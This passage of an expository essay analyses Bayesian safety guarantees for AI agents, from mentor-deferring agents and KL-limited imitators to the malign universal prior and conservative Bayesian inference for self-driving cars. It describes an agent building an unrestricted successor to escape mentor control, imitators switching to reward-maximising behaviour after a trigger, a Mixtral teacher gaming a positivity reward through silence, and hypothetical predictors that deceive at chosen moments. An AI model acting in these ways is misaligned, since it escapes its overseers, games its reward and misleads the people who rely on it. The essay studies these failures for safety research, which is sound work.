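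The agent measures its prospects by a weighted average of future rewards in which later rewards count for less. If this value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes the next action. Let p be the posterior probability that every reward from now on will be −L. Since no reward exceeds 1, the value is at most

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − (L + 1) × p

and the mentor takes over if p is at least 2 / (L + 1). With L at a million, a probability of two in a million is enough.

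The size of p depends on how unusual the moment is. Ebtekar and Cohen measure this by stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment. Low stopping complexity indicates novelty. If the agent has just sent its first email to the White House, a short program can identify that moment by halting at the first such email. A program that identifies the 48,613th routine booking would also have to contain the number 48,613, unless something else about that booking made it easy to identify.

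Suppose a program of k bits halts at the present moment. Fixed code of i bits can combine it with any program for the world. The combined program behaves like the original until the k-bit program halts, then gives reward −L from then on. It fits the past as well as the original does and is i + k bits longer. Since this works for every program that fits the history, the posterior probability that −L starts now is at least 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺ᵏ⁾. A large enough L therefore makes the agent defer to the mentor.

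For an event E, let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that can tell from the history whether E has just occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the optimising part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. A larger L extends the protection to repetitions. With L at 1,000 times this minimum, mentors must be responsible for at least the first 36 occurrences.

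The prior of the true theory does not appear in this condition. This improves on the pessimistic agent, because the designers no longer have to guess how long the true theory is. They do have to guess K(E), the description length of the catastrophe, because L covers only catastrophes with descriptions up to some length. A precise test for "serious harm to people" might be very long.

They also need C. It includes i, which is the length of the code that joins a world to a halting program, and the length of the extra code that turns a test for E into a program that halts when E first occurs. Both lengths depend on the universal machine. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that C exists and does not depend on E, but they do not calculate it for any machine. So a machine-dependent constant appears again, this time in an exponent. If one language needs 720 more bits than another for the same code, L has to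 be 2⁷²⁰ times larger.

A larger L also means more deferrals. Real rewards are never negative, so each time the agent expects a heavy loss and none comes, the theories that predicted it lose weight. This limits the expected number of steps on which the value falls to −1 or below:

expected number of safety deferrals ≤ L / (1 − γ) × ln(1 / P(T*))

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of each reward relative to the one a step earlier. Suppose K(E) is 20 bits, less than three characters of text, and C is 30 bits. Then L must be at least 2⁵⁰, about 1.13 × 10¹⁵. With γ at 0.99 and a true theory of 1,000 bits, the bound is roughly 1.13 × 10¹⁵ × 100 × 693, or 8 × 10¹⁹ deferrals. At one action per second, they would take about 2.5 trillion years. The real number could be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that. The bound grows only with the logarithm of 1 / P(T*), whereas the bound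 for the cautious imitator in the previous section grew with the fourth power.

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. These periods slowly become rarer. On the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's proof, with γ at 0.99, they would take up about 70 per cent of steps around the millionth step and 4 per cent around the trillionth.

The agent avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty, and its guarantee is only as good as its mentors. The agent is also uncomputable, although Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks may approximate a universal prior closely enough to make something similar possible. They also mention that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

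### Imitators and simple new behaviour

Copies with exceptions have the opposite effect when the theories describe a person the AI is supposed to imitate. Developers of language models often start from a base model that predicts human text, then train it with reinforcement learning. To keep the trained model from straying too far, they penalise its KL divergence from the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this penalty would restrain a very capable agent if the base model were a Bayesian imitator with a universal prior.

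A simplicity prior would not restrain the agent much. For every theory of how the person behaves, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event E and then predicts that the person will pursue maximum reward. If this exception takes Δ extra bits to describe, such theories hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior until E happens. An agent can wait for E and then switch to nearly reward-maximising behaviour with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits, even if the person would never behave that way. Δ is small when both the event and the reward are simple to describe.

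More training data hardly helps. Some simple events occur during the extra training, so the agent has to wait for a slightly more complicated event that hasn't occurred yet. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

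Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student and another played a teacher. The teacher was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded, within a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Ten nats correspond to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who kept answering with silence. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the original model's conversations better about 85 per cent of the time at 10 nats and 89 per cent at 20.

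The experiment supports the claim that predictive models allow simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It does not test the theorem's assumption that pursuing maximum reward is simple enough to be allowed in this way, because the observed behaviour, silence, is simple for other reasons.

Cohen and colleagues would instead use the cautious imitator from the previous section as the base model. If the true theory of the person is in its cautious set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A KL limit measured against the imitator is then at least as strict as one measured against the person. They know of no practical way to compute the imitator, so the remedy remains untested.

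A universal prior always leaves some weight on simple, unprecedented possibilities. This weight makes the Golden Handcuffs agent more cautious, but it allows an imitator to take unprecedented actions. A developer who adopts the prior for its breadth therefore still has to check how the rest of the system uses that weight.

### Is the universal prior malign?

The exceptions so far have been arbitrary. One program in the prior predicts disaster on Tuesday and another predicts it on Wednesday, neither for any purpose. But in a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that some short programs would contain agents who give wrong predictions on purpose. Xu's essay presents the argument more fully.

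A very short program can specify an entire universe with simple laws, and if it runs long enough, intelligent beings may evolve there. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify such a universe and a rule for reading off part of what happens in it. The beings might realise that people elsewhere use a universal prior for important decisions, and that anything the beings themselves write in an easily read part of their universe counts as a prediction. They could simulate our world and publish accurate predictions until their program had a high posterior, then change a prediction at a moment they cared about.

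Such a roundabout program has to compete with an honest one, which must specify our universe and also locate one particular camera or data feed inside it. That takes many bits. The beings can work out which data feeds matter, so their program does not need to contain that information. They can also concentrate on people whose choice of language gives the beings' own universe a short description. Xu guesses that this would narrow their attention to between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand would be important enough to interest them. Together, these guesses give their program an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. That is small compared with the hundreds of bits that can depend on the language alone, so the estimate is weak evidence either way.

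A program that predicts correctly and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Writing the cheating into the program would make it longer, but here the beings decide to cheat, and their decision follows from the laws of their universe, so it adds no length.

Another objection is that the beings cannot see which part of their universe anyone reads, so they do not know where to write. In the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano replied to a critic by retelling the argument as a story about our own civilisation. Xu adds that the beings could write in many places at once. An honest program also has to specify where to read, so this requirement does not count against the beings alone.

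The limit on prediction errors offers some reassurance, since a program loses weight whenever it predicts badly. In the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one reader notes that the limit still holds even if the prior covers only programs below a certain length and running time. Another answers that a program with goals could wait as long as necessary before making the one false prediction that serves them. For a safety certificate, the second reader's argument is stronger, because the theorem limits the number of errors but not how much damage each one does.

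In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the beings could do the necessary calculations. They would have to understand how other people use the universal prior while having much less computing power than it takes to use it. Someone replying in the same discussion accepts that they would need a more efficient method of prediction, but considers this normal, since algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in speed.

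Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument that the universal prior is malign, but now takes it more seriously. A universal prior does not assume that the predictor is a machine inside the world it predicts, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor on a robot rather than, say, the inside of a star. A hypothesis about a universe whose inhabitants care only about influencing decision-makers needs almost no extra bits for part of that information. But Wyeth also lists many conditions. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, have a lot of spare computing power, and contain beings who care strongly about influencing other universes. Moments that are simple to pick out also become rarer over time, so a predictor should eventually learn that nobody is intervening, though this could take many years. Wyeth guesses that the universal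 prior is probably not malign "in practice".

The damage malign theories could do to a certificate depends on how the certificate uses the posterior. An average over the posterior is vulnerable, because malign theories with most of the weight could make a dangerous action look safe. The cautious set resists this as long as it contains the true theory. Malign theories could still raise the harm bound, and the beings inside a single malign theory could block any action they disliked by predicting that it would end in disaster.

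## The view that a certificate should hold for the worst prior in a stated set

Someone still has to choose the language for a universal prior, though its advocates hoped to spare assessors a choice of prior, and the choice of language can outweigh a great deal of data. Robust Bayesian analysis assumes that nobody can defend one exact prior. The assessor states a set of priors, works out the conclusion under each, and reports the range. Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the subject as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. A safety certificate depends only on the worst conclusion in the range, so the harm bound has to hold under the least favourable prior in the set.

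In the example with theories A and B, suppose several assessors can agree only that the prior on B lies between 0.4 and 0.7. After 300 harmless actions, the averaged risk of the next action is about 0.0004 with a prior of 0.4 and 0.0011 with a prior of 0.7. The guardrail blocks an action if its risk is above 0.001 under any prior in the range, so it blocks this one, even though the middle of the range, a prior of 0.55, gives about 0.0007. Another 17 harmless actions would bring the highest risk below 0.001, and all the assessors could then sign the certificate without settling their disagreement about the prior. But they must still agree on where the range ends, because with an upper limit of 0.65 instead of 0.7, the action would have passed without the extra 17.

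### Ways to state the set

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study sets that surround one base prior. The assessor names a base prior π₀ and a fraction ε of it that may be wrong. The set then contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε) × π₀ + ε × q

where q, the contamination, is another distribution over the theories. The range from 0.4 to 0.7 is a set of this kind. Its base prior gives B a probability of 4/7, or about 0.57, and ε is 0.3. If q gives B no weight, the result is 0.4, and if q gives B all its weight, the result is 0.7. Berger and Berliner also consider limits on the shape of q, for example that it must be symmetric with a single peak. Such limits can matter a lot, because an unrestricted q can put all its weight on whichever theory makes the answer worst.

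Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, reviews several alternatives. A density-ratio class sets lower and upper limits on the weight of each theory. A quantile class fixes the probabilities of a few ranges ("90 per cent that the failure rate is below this figure") and leaves everything else open. People find quantiles natural to state, but Pericchi warns that the class includes some very wild priors. Using the set of all possible priors would avoid any argument about which priors to include, but it usually gives a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.

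### Conservative Bayesian inference

Safety engineers have worked out the quantile version in most detail, under the name of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011. Early applications concerned equipment such as nuclear protection systems, where any failure is serious, so the theorems covered only records without failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended them to records with a few failures, since self-driving cars have accidents. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account.

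The unknown quantity is X, the probability of a fatal accident in any given mile. The model takes X to be the same for every mile and the miles to be independent. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior over all values of X, and assessors often pick a mathematically convenient curve. The curve brings in assumptions that nobody has evidence for, and when the record contains few accidents or none, those assumptions can largely determine the answer. CBI asks only for beliefs that the assessor can argue for. In the vehicle example there are two:

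- With probability θ, X is at or below g, the engineering goal that the developers tried to meet.
- X is certainly no lower than some tiny floor, such as 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre can burst on a car with perfect software.

Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. The assessor wants to claim that X is at most p, a less demanding figure than g, and needs the lowest posterior probability of that claim under any of these priors. Zhao and colleagues prove that a prior that puts all its probability on just two values of X attains this minimum.

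The proof first divides the prior into three parts, according to whether X is at most g, between g and p, or above p. Within each part, a single value of X can replace the whole range of values without changing the probability of the record, so the prior reduces to three points. Weight on the middle point supports the claim, because X is still below p there. Moving this weight above p lowers the posterior probability of the claim, so the least favourable prior has no weight between g and p. If the record contains no accidents, the posterior is lowest when the lower point makes that record as improbable as its range allows and the upper point makes it as probable as its range allows. The lower point is therefore at g, and the upper point is just above p.

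The lowest confidence in the claim after n miles without a fatal accident is therefore

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is Bayes' rule for two theories, one with a harm rate of g and the other with a harm rate of p. Setting it equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives

n = ln[ c / (1 − c) × (1 − θ) / θ ] / ln[ (1 − g) / (1 − p) ]

For small rates the denominator is almost exactly p − g.

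### The vehicle figures

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ for a claim of human-level safety. Zhao and colleagues set a goal 100 times stricter, so g is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and p − g is about 1.079 × 10⁻⁸. With c at 0.95, c / (1 − c) is 19.

| Prior confidence θ that the car meets the goal | 19 × (1 − θ) / θ | Natural logarithm | Miles needed without a fatal accident |
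|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.11 | 0.747 | 69 million |
| 0.5 | 19 | 2.944 | 273 million |
| 0.1 | 171 | 5.142 | 476 million |

A RAND Corporation study used classical statistics, which need no prior, and arrived at 275 million miles (ln 20 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). CBI requires fewer miles than this if the assessor has strong prior confidence and more if the assessor has little. The two methods roughly agree when the prior confidence is one half.

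The comparison is inexact because "95 per cent confidence" means something different in each method. In the classical calculation, it means that a car with a rate above p would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. In CBI, it means that anyone whose prior fits the stated beliefs can be at least 95 per cent sure that the rate is no higher than p.

The figure of 69 million depends on being 90 per cent sure, before any road test, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulations, or from a separate safety system that does little more than stop the car and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. It is harder to see what could support such confidence in an advanced general-purpose AI. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025)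 examined a fragment of an argument that an AI system cannot help much with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven independent parts, all of which had to hold. An overall confidence of 95 per cent required 99.3 per cent in each part, and Barrett and colleagues expect that developers would find it very hard to justify such figures. They also used language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but does not ensure that they are correct.

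Someone might also object that the least favourable prior is absurd, because nobody thinks that a car's accident rate must be one of two exact numbers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, reply that the assessor need not hold this prior. It is enough that someone could hold it without contradicting the stated evidence, because that person's doubts would be justified. This is a good reply when the certificate is meant to persuade outsiders. An assessor who finds the two-point prior unreasonable can state a further belief that rules it out, but must then defend that belief too.

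The earlier example considered only theories A and B, so it left out every harm rate between 0.0001 and 0.01, and these are the hardest rates to exclude with a short record. CBI takes them into account. Under CBI, an assessor who is 50 per cent sure that the harm rate is at most 0.0001 can claim, after 300 harmless actions, about 95 per cent confidence that it is at most 0.01, which matches the posterior of 0.048 on theory B. But the assessor can claim only about 57 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 0.001, and would need about 3,270 harmless actions to raise that to 95 per cent.

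### Why testing cannot support a claim better than the goal

If the assessor claims a rate p below g, the formula no longer applies and the lowest confidence is zero, however many miles the car drives. The stated beliefs specify the probability θ that X is at or below g, but not how far below g it might be. The set therefore includes a prior that puts all of θ at g itself and the remaining probability above g. This prior gives every rate below g a probability of zero, which stays zero when updated by Bayes' rule.

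Claims slightly weaker than the goal are possible but require many miles, because p − g in the denominator becomes very small. With θ at 0.9, CBI requires more miles than the classical method once p is less than about a third above g. An assessor who wants to claim more must state and defend a further belief about lower rates.

Naming a stricter goal is not always safer for the developer. It allows stronger claims, but the assessor will usually have less confidence (θ) that the car meets it, and a lower θ raises the required mileage.

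### After a failure

A recorded death changes where the least favourable prior puts its lower point. The death is the strongest evidence against the claim if a car that meets its goal would hardly ever cause one, so the weight θ moves from g down to the floor of 10⁻¹⁵. By Zhao and colleagues' formula for this case, with θ at 0.9, claiming human-level safety requires about 1.56 billion miles in total with one death, compared with 69 million without a death.

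The floor does not affect the calculation for a clean record, so an assessor might set it without much thought, but it matters a great deal after a death. Raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would reduce the 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million. Lowering it to zero would make recovery impossible, because the least favourable prior could then put all of θ on cars that never have fatal accidents, and the death would rule those cars out.

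Zhao and colleagues compare the methods at a stricter bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ with one death. The classical method requires 243 million miles, a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion, and CBI with θ = 0.9 requires 3.88 billion. With 43 deaths and a bound of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, the uniform prior requires 6.4 billion miles and CBI requires about 79 billion. Nobody will complete a test of that length before selling cars, though a large fleet might cover the distance in use.

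Developers would also like evidence about an old version of their software to count for a new one. The assessor may have confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident and φ is 0.99, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. With φ at 0.8 it needs around 170 million, more than the 69 million that would suffice for a version assessed from scratch with θ at 0.9. It needs more because the assessor's only belief about the new version is a comparison with the old one, and the remaining 20 per cent allows for an excellent old version and a new one whose accident rate is just above the permitted one. Past a certain point, further good results from the old version weaken the case for the new version, because they make this combination more probable.

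### No prior is the worst for every quantity

Zhao and colleagues warn against computing the least favourable prior for one quantity and then using it for another. The error is always optimistic, because the second quantity has its own least favourable prior.

The example with theories A and B shows how this can happen. An assessor is again 50 per cent sure that the harm rate is at most 0.0001. For the claim that the rate is at most 0.01, the least favourable prior puts half its weight on 0.0001 and half on 0.01, giving even odds between A and B. Under that prior, the average risk of the next action after 300 harmless ones is about 0.0006, and the guardrail allows the action. But 300 harmless actions are strong evidence against a rate of 0.01 and much weaker evidence against a rate of 0.0043, which would still cause considerable harm. If the prior puts the second half of its weight on 0.0043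 instead, the average risk is 0.00103 and the guardrail blocks the action. Both priors fit the assessor's stated belief, so a certificate based on the first would be less cautious than it appears.

In a later paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve a family of such problems for software that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system. The assessor assigns probabilities to any number of ranges of the failure rate and seeks the lowest probability, consistent with those beliefs, that the software will handle the next m demands without failing. The least favourable prior again puts each range's probability at a single point. Most of these points lie at the ends of their ranges, and the theorem gives equations for the rest. Their positions depend on m and the record as well as on the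 beliefs, so Salako and Muhammad describe this kind of conservatism as "relative, not absolute".

Salako and Muhammad measure how much an ordinary prior can contribute to a safety claim without anyone noticing. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough to give the next 46 demands a 99 per cent chance of success. They then keep only the weight that the uniform prior gives to rates below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. For the same claim to hold under every prior with those three weights, the system needs 46,861 failure-free demands. An assessor who could justify the uniform prior's shape within the three ranges would need only about a tenth as many. As the assessor divides the ranges more finely, the answer from conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) approaches the ordinary one.

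With one failure on record, the totals are 9,229 demands for the uniform prior and 52,320 for CBI. The position of the boundary, here 10⁻⁴, then becomes critical, because a single failure would put the 99 per cent claim permanently out of reach if the boundary were above roughly 0.00022. The failure would eliminate the weight that the least favourable prior had placed on perfect software. The lowest failure rate with any weight left could then be the boundary itself, which would be too high for the claim.

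### What a set of priors does not cover

CBI guarantees the lowest answer for a given record and statistical model, but either can be flawed. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper deals with flaws in the record. Its example is a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger, but a coarse log may record only that it failed. The assessor is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and wants to be 95 per cent confident of a weaker bound.

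The log's level of detail has no effect before the first failure but a large effect after it. Suppose the monitor fails after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. If the log records the type of failure, and the probability of each type has a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, the monitor needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain the assessor's confidence. With the coarse log, it needs about a thousandth as many. If the assessor can defend a floor only for the two types together, no finite number of correct decisions is enough with the detailed log.

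An unlabelled failure could be a missed danger or a false alarm, and even a good monitor will occasionally produce one or the other. But if the log shows a missed danger, the least favourable prior can suppose that good monitors fail almost exclusively through false alarms, which makes the missed danger strong evidence of a bad monitor. Ignoring the types therefore leads to a far weaker requirement, though an assessor may think it cautious. When the log doesn't distinguish the types, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible assignment of types and reporting the lowest confidence.

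The statistical model is the other weak point, especially its assumption that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another, and let the assessor give some weight to correlation. In one of their examples, the assessor is 75 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim that it is no higher than 10⁻⁴. Tests without failures raise confidence in the claim at first, but an extremely long run of them lowers it towards zero, because it begins to suggest that the tests were easy and similar or that failures were not being detected properly. In some cases, a few isolated failures would make the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence against correlation.

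Confidence does not collapse in this way if the prior allows for the software being free of faults. With a prior probability of 0.7 that it is fault-free and 0.1 that successive tests are positively correlated, the lowest confidence across the set of priors levels off at 0.7 / 0.8, or about 88 per cent. That is below the 95 per cent that assessors often want, and more testing of the same kind cannot raise it past this limit.

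### From one failure rate to theories of the whole world

CBI works because a single number, X, determines both how well a theory fits the record and how much harm it predicts. A theory with a high accident rate fits a long clean record poorly. Theories of the whole world have no such link between past and future. The earlier sections described programs that reproduce any record perfectly and then predict disaster. A quantile belief such as "90 per cent that the risk is low" still allows a prior that puts the other 10 per cent on one of these programs.

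A contamination class has the same problem. If the base prior gives A and B even odds, ε is only 0.01, and q ranges over all programs, the least favourable prior puts all the contamination on a program that lists the 300 harmless actions and predicts certain harm from the next. The record has a probability of 1 under this program and about 0.51 under the base prior, so the average risk rises from 0.0006 to about 0.02. The risk would meet the threshold of 0.001 only if ε were below about 0.0002.

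Richer observations, such as camera data at millions of bits per second, make this far worse. Suppose each action also produces just one bit of data that A and B can predict no better than a coin toss. The base prior then gives the full record a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹¹, while a program that lists the record still gives it probability 1. Even if ε is one in a trillion, the worst-case risk is practically 1.

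*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that Bayesian conclusions are robust if the number of possible outcomes is finite or only a few features of the data-generating process are unknown. In continuous settings, and in fine-grained approximations to them, an arbitrarily small change to the prior and the model can produce any posterior conclusion. Two people with nearly identical models could reach opposite conclusions from the same data, however much data they have. CBI avoids this problem because it reduces the world to one or two unknown rates and each test to a handful of outcomes. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) suggests that the brittle case is more realistic, since people usually know a finite number of facts about a prior and leave infinitely many details unspecified.

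Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in an update under the first paper's title, attribute the brittleness to choosing the worst prior after seeing the data, which may have been extremely improbable under some of the priors in the set. An assessor who had to name the worst prior in advance could not have picked the program that lists the record. For an accident-free record, the least favourable prior in CBI does not depend on the record's length, so an assessor could name it before the test.

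A robust certificate for whole-world theories would need a set of priors that does not let a theory gain weight just for matching the data after the fact. A density-ratio class is one such set. The assessor names a base prior and allows each theory's weight to be raised or lowered by a factor of at most F, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. After any amount of data, the average risk is then at most F² times what it would be under the base prior. If F is 2, a risk of 0.0001 under the base prior cannot rise above 0.0004, and a program that simply lists the observed data can get at most twice its base weight before rescaling.

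To get this stability, the assessor again needs a base prior over all the theories and has to justify F. Pericchi notes that the limits in a density-ratio class can be very difficult to assess. The universal prior is an obvious candidate for the base. But for a set to include priors based on two languages whose descriptions of the same theory differ by 720 bits, F² would have to be at least 2⁷²⁰, and the bound on risk would be useless. The assessor therefore has to exclude most such differences from the set and explain why.

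A robust certificate also has to be computable. The two-point theorem reduces a search over infinitely many priors to a one-line formula, but nobody has a comparable theorem for programs or neural networks. Bengio and colleagues expect even the posterior from a single prior to be intractable in most cases. They propose adding safety margins for approximation error and having the system abstain when its uncertainty is large. A robust certificate would need margins that cover the approximation error under every prior in the set, including the least favourable one, and nothing in ordinary training ensures a good approximation for that prior.

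## The view that beliefs should be sets of probabilities

In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), Peter Walley treated the set of probabilities as the assessor's belief itself. If the evidence does not justify an exact number, the assessor has no exact probability, and the range fully describes what they believe. Walley rejected the robust Bayesian interpretation, in which the assessor reports a range because they cannot say which prior in the set is correct, and more evidence or harder thinking might in principle shrink the set to a single prior.

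In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an example that shows the appeal of this view. One urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and the observer has no idea how many are red. Another holds exactly 50 of each. Someone with a single symmetric prior gives a red draw a probability of 0.5 from either urn, despite knowing the contents of only one. Someone who uses sets of probabilities gives 0.5 for the known urn and every probability from 0 to 1 for the unknown one. If they learn that the unknown urn holds at most 25 red balls, they narrow the range to between 0 and 0.25. Such uncertainty is often called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainty.

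A single prior does distinguish the urns, as a Bayesian can point out, because a few red draws would change the probability for the unknown urn and leave the other at 0.5. But a safety certificate reports the current probability, which is the same for both urns.

### Lower and upper probabilities

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of harm therefore equals 1 minus the lower probability of no harm. A certificate based on sets would state the upper probability of harm.

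Walley explains these numbers through bets on a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. The lower probability is the highest price a person would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. At prices in between, they do neither. A person with an exact probability of 0.3 has to buy at 29p and sell at 31p, however weak the evidence for 0.3.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that is closed and convex. Closed means the set includes its boundary, so the smallest and largest probabilities exist. Convex means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them. The probabilities from 0 to 0.25 together with those from 0.75 to 1 do not form a convex set, because the average of 0.25 and 0.75 is 0.5, which falls in the gap between the two ranges. The argument for filling the gap is that someone who considers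 two distributions possible, and has no view on which is likelier, should also allow for a coin toss between them. Filling it never changes a harm bound, because an average cannot lie outside the values it averages.

To update a credal set, Walley's generalized Bayes rule applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and takes the lowest and highest results. Walley states it for the expected value of any quantity f, such as the cost of an accident. The lower expected value of f given data D is the number μ for which

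lower expected value of [(f − μ) × 1(D)] = 0

where 1(D) is 1 if D occurs and 0 if it does not. The rule requires the lower probability of D to be above zero.

In the running example, where theories A and B have harm rates of 0.0001 and 0.01, a belief in B between 0.4 and 0.7 gives the same range of risk as robust analysis, 0.0004 to 0.0011 after 300 harmless actions. A robust analyst may see the width of that range as a sign that the analysis is unfinished, but Walley would accept the range as the final answer if the evidence supports nothing narrower. The range need not narrow as data arrive, and sometimes it widens, an effect known as dilation.

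The generalized Bayes rule also has the less attractive property of keeping every distribution in the set, however badly it predicted the data. A prior of 0.4 on B gives the clean record a probability of 0.60, and a prior of 0.7 gives it 0.33. The update treats both equally, and the harm bound comes from the 0.7 prior, which predicted the record less well.

### Three heads in ten tosses

A coin with an unknown bias is the standard example of a credal set that learns. The prior for the probability of heads is a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which behaves as if the person had already seen α heads and β tails. After k heads in n real tosses, the expected probability of heads is

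(α + k) / (α + β + n)

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lets the parameters α and β of a Beta prior each take any value from 1 to 3. Before any tosses, the expected probability of heads ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. If 3 of 10 tosses then come up heads, the range narrows to between 4/14, or 0.29 (α = 1, β = 3), and 6/14, or 0.43 (α = 3, β = 1). (The paper prints a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which does not follow from its priors.) A single Beta(2, 2) prior would have given 0.36 without showing how much that figure depended on the choice of prior.

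The width of the range is 2 / (n + 4), so it falls from 0.14 after 10 tosses to 0.02 after 100. This narrowing is less reassuring when the event is harm and harm never occurs, because both ends of the range shrink with more harmless actions but the upper end stays three times as high as the lower one. After 300 harmless actions, the same priors give an expected harm rate between 1/304 and 3/304, or 0.0033 and 0.0099.

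### Why complete ignorance cannot learn

If beliefs can be sets of probabilities, the most modest prior might seem to be the largest possible set, which statisticians call a vacuous prior. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, describes a completely ignorant person as one who answers "between 0 and 1" when asked for the prior probability of any hypothesis that is neither certain nor impossible.

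Under the generalized Bayes rule, a vacuous prior stays vacuous. Suppose α and β in the coin example can be any positive numbers. After 3 heads in 10 tosses, a prior with a million imaginary heads and one imaginary tail gives an expected probability of heads above 0.9999, and swapping the two numbers gives one below 0.00001. More tosses do not narrow the range, because the set always contains priors with still more imaginary tosses. The same happens with theories A and B. The 300 harmless actions divide the odds on B by about 20, but prior odds of 20 million to 1 on B still become about a million to 1. If the prior probability of B can be anything between 0 and 1, the posterior probability can be too.

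Walley's solution for coins limits the total number of imaginary tosses to a fixed number s and allows any split between heads and tails. After k heads in n tosses, the range is then

from k / (n + s) to (k + s) / (n + s)

Before the first toss, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1, so the person has no opinion about whether the coin will land heads. After 3 heads in 10 tosses, with s = 2, it ranges from 0.25 to 0.42. The person can learn because choosing s commits them to a rate of learning. An assessor who wants to avoid choosing a prior therefore still has to choose s, and that choice affects how much evidence a certificate needs. With no harm in n actions, the upper harm rate is s / (n + s), and bringing it down to 0.001 takes 999 harmless actions if s is 1 and 9,990 if s is 10.

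Martin wants to keep the vacuous prior and change the method of inference instead. The argument rests on the false confidence theorem, which Balch and colleagues published in 2019. The theorem applies to any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution over an unknown quantity. For any probability and any frequency below 1, there is a false hypothesis to which the method will assign more than that probability, more often than that frequency. The theorem holds for every prior, so a better prior cannot remove the problem.

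Balch and colleagues came to the theorem through satellite collisions. Suppose two satellites collide if they pass within 20 metres of each other, and that tracking errors have a standard deviation of 200 metres in each of two directions. With no other information, the calculated probability of a collision never exceeds about 0.005, even when the best estimate is a direct hit. If the tracking gets ten times worse, the maximum falls to 0.00005, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 would never sound an alarm. Poor data spread the probability over so many near misses that "no collision" always looks nearly certain.

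Martin's alternative assigns each hypothesis a lower and an upper probability, which it derives from the likelihood without a prior. It calibrates them so that the lower probability of a false hypothesis is rarely high. This shows that one can start out ignorant about a parameter and still learn about it if one gives up the generalized Bayes rule. But the calibration depends on a statistical model, which specifies the possible values of the unknown and what each predicts. If the hypotheses are theories of the whole world, programs that list the record so far and then predict disaster would still count as fully plausible.

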